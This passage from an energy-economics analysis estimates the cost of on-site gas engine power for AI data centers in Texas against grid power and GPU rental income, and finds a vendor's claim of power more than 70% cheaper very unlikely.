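Every $1 change in the price of gas per million Btu changes the total by about $9 per MWh, because an engine at 43% efficiency burns 8.8 million Btu per MWh (higher heating value). The estimates also assume that the plant runs for many years. If the owner used it for five years while waiting for a grid connection and then sold it for half its original cost, the lower estimate would rise by about $20 per MWh at an interest rate of 8%.

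Newkirk and colleagues use a grid price of $55 per MWh for Houston in 2022 dollars, or a little over $60 today. They describe their grid costs as a lower bound, and new transmission charges could raise them. On these figures, power from the engines costs from a fifth more than grid power to twice as much.

The difference is small compared with what the computers can earn. By Newkirk and colleagues' figures, a 400 MW site could hold about 305,000 H100 chips, which would bring in $6.4 billion a year at a rent of $2.40 per chip per hour. Even at the higher estimate, on-site power would add about $160 million a year in costs, less than ten days of rent. This comparison overstates the benefit of speed, because a developer who expects a late grid connection can delay buying the chips.

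Newkirk and colleagues still found that gas was rarely the best choice after they included the value of getting power sooner. Solar power with batteries was best in most of the country, and the grid was best in East Texas. But they modeled turbines that take four years to build, not engines, and assumed a three-year wait for the grid in East Texas. The best choice could be different for a developer who can get engines sooner or who faces a longer wait for the grid.

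### Titus's claim of power over 70% cheaper

Titus Low Carbon Ventures advertises that its approach cuts a data center's power price by more than 70% compared with parks that have only a grid connection. If grid power costs $62 per MWh, Titus would have to charge less than $19, but the engines' fuel alone costs $26 in the lower estimate.

Titus also counts on its solar and wind farms and on grid sales for the saving. Solar and wind mainly save fuel and some maintenance, because the site still needs its engines for calm nights. Even if solar and wind supplied half the electricity for free, the total in the lower estimate would fall only from $75 to about $56.

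Grid sales would have to cover the remaining $37 per MWh, or a little over $100 million a year. If the site sold 100 MW all year, it would need a profit of about $120 per MWh, far above the usual wholesale price of $30 to $40. Prices can reach thousands of dollars per MWh during shortages, so a plant with spare engines might earn enough in an exceptional year, but a tenant couldn't rely on that for a long contract.

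A saving of more than 70% over ordinary Texas electricity prices is very unlikely. The claim could be true with a different baseline. Power at $75 is 70% cheaper than power at $250, so Titus may have included large connection costs or the cost of waiting for the grid in its baseline. Titus gave neither its baseline nor its calculation in the release.
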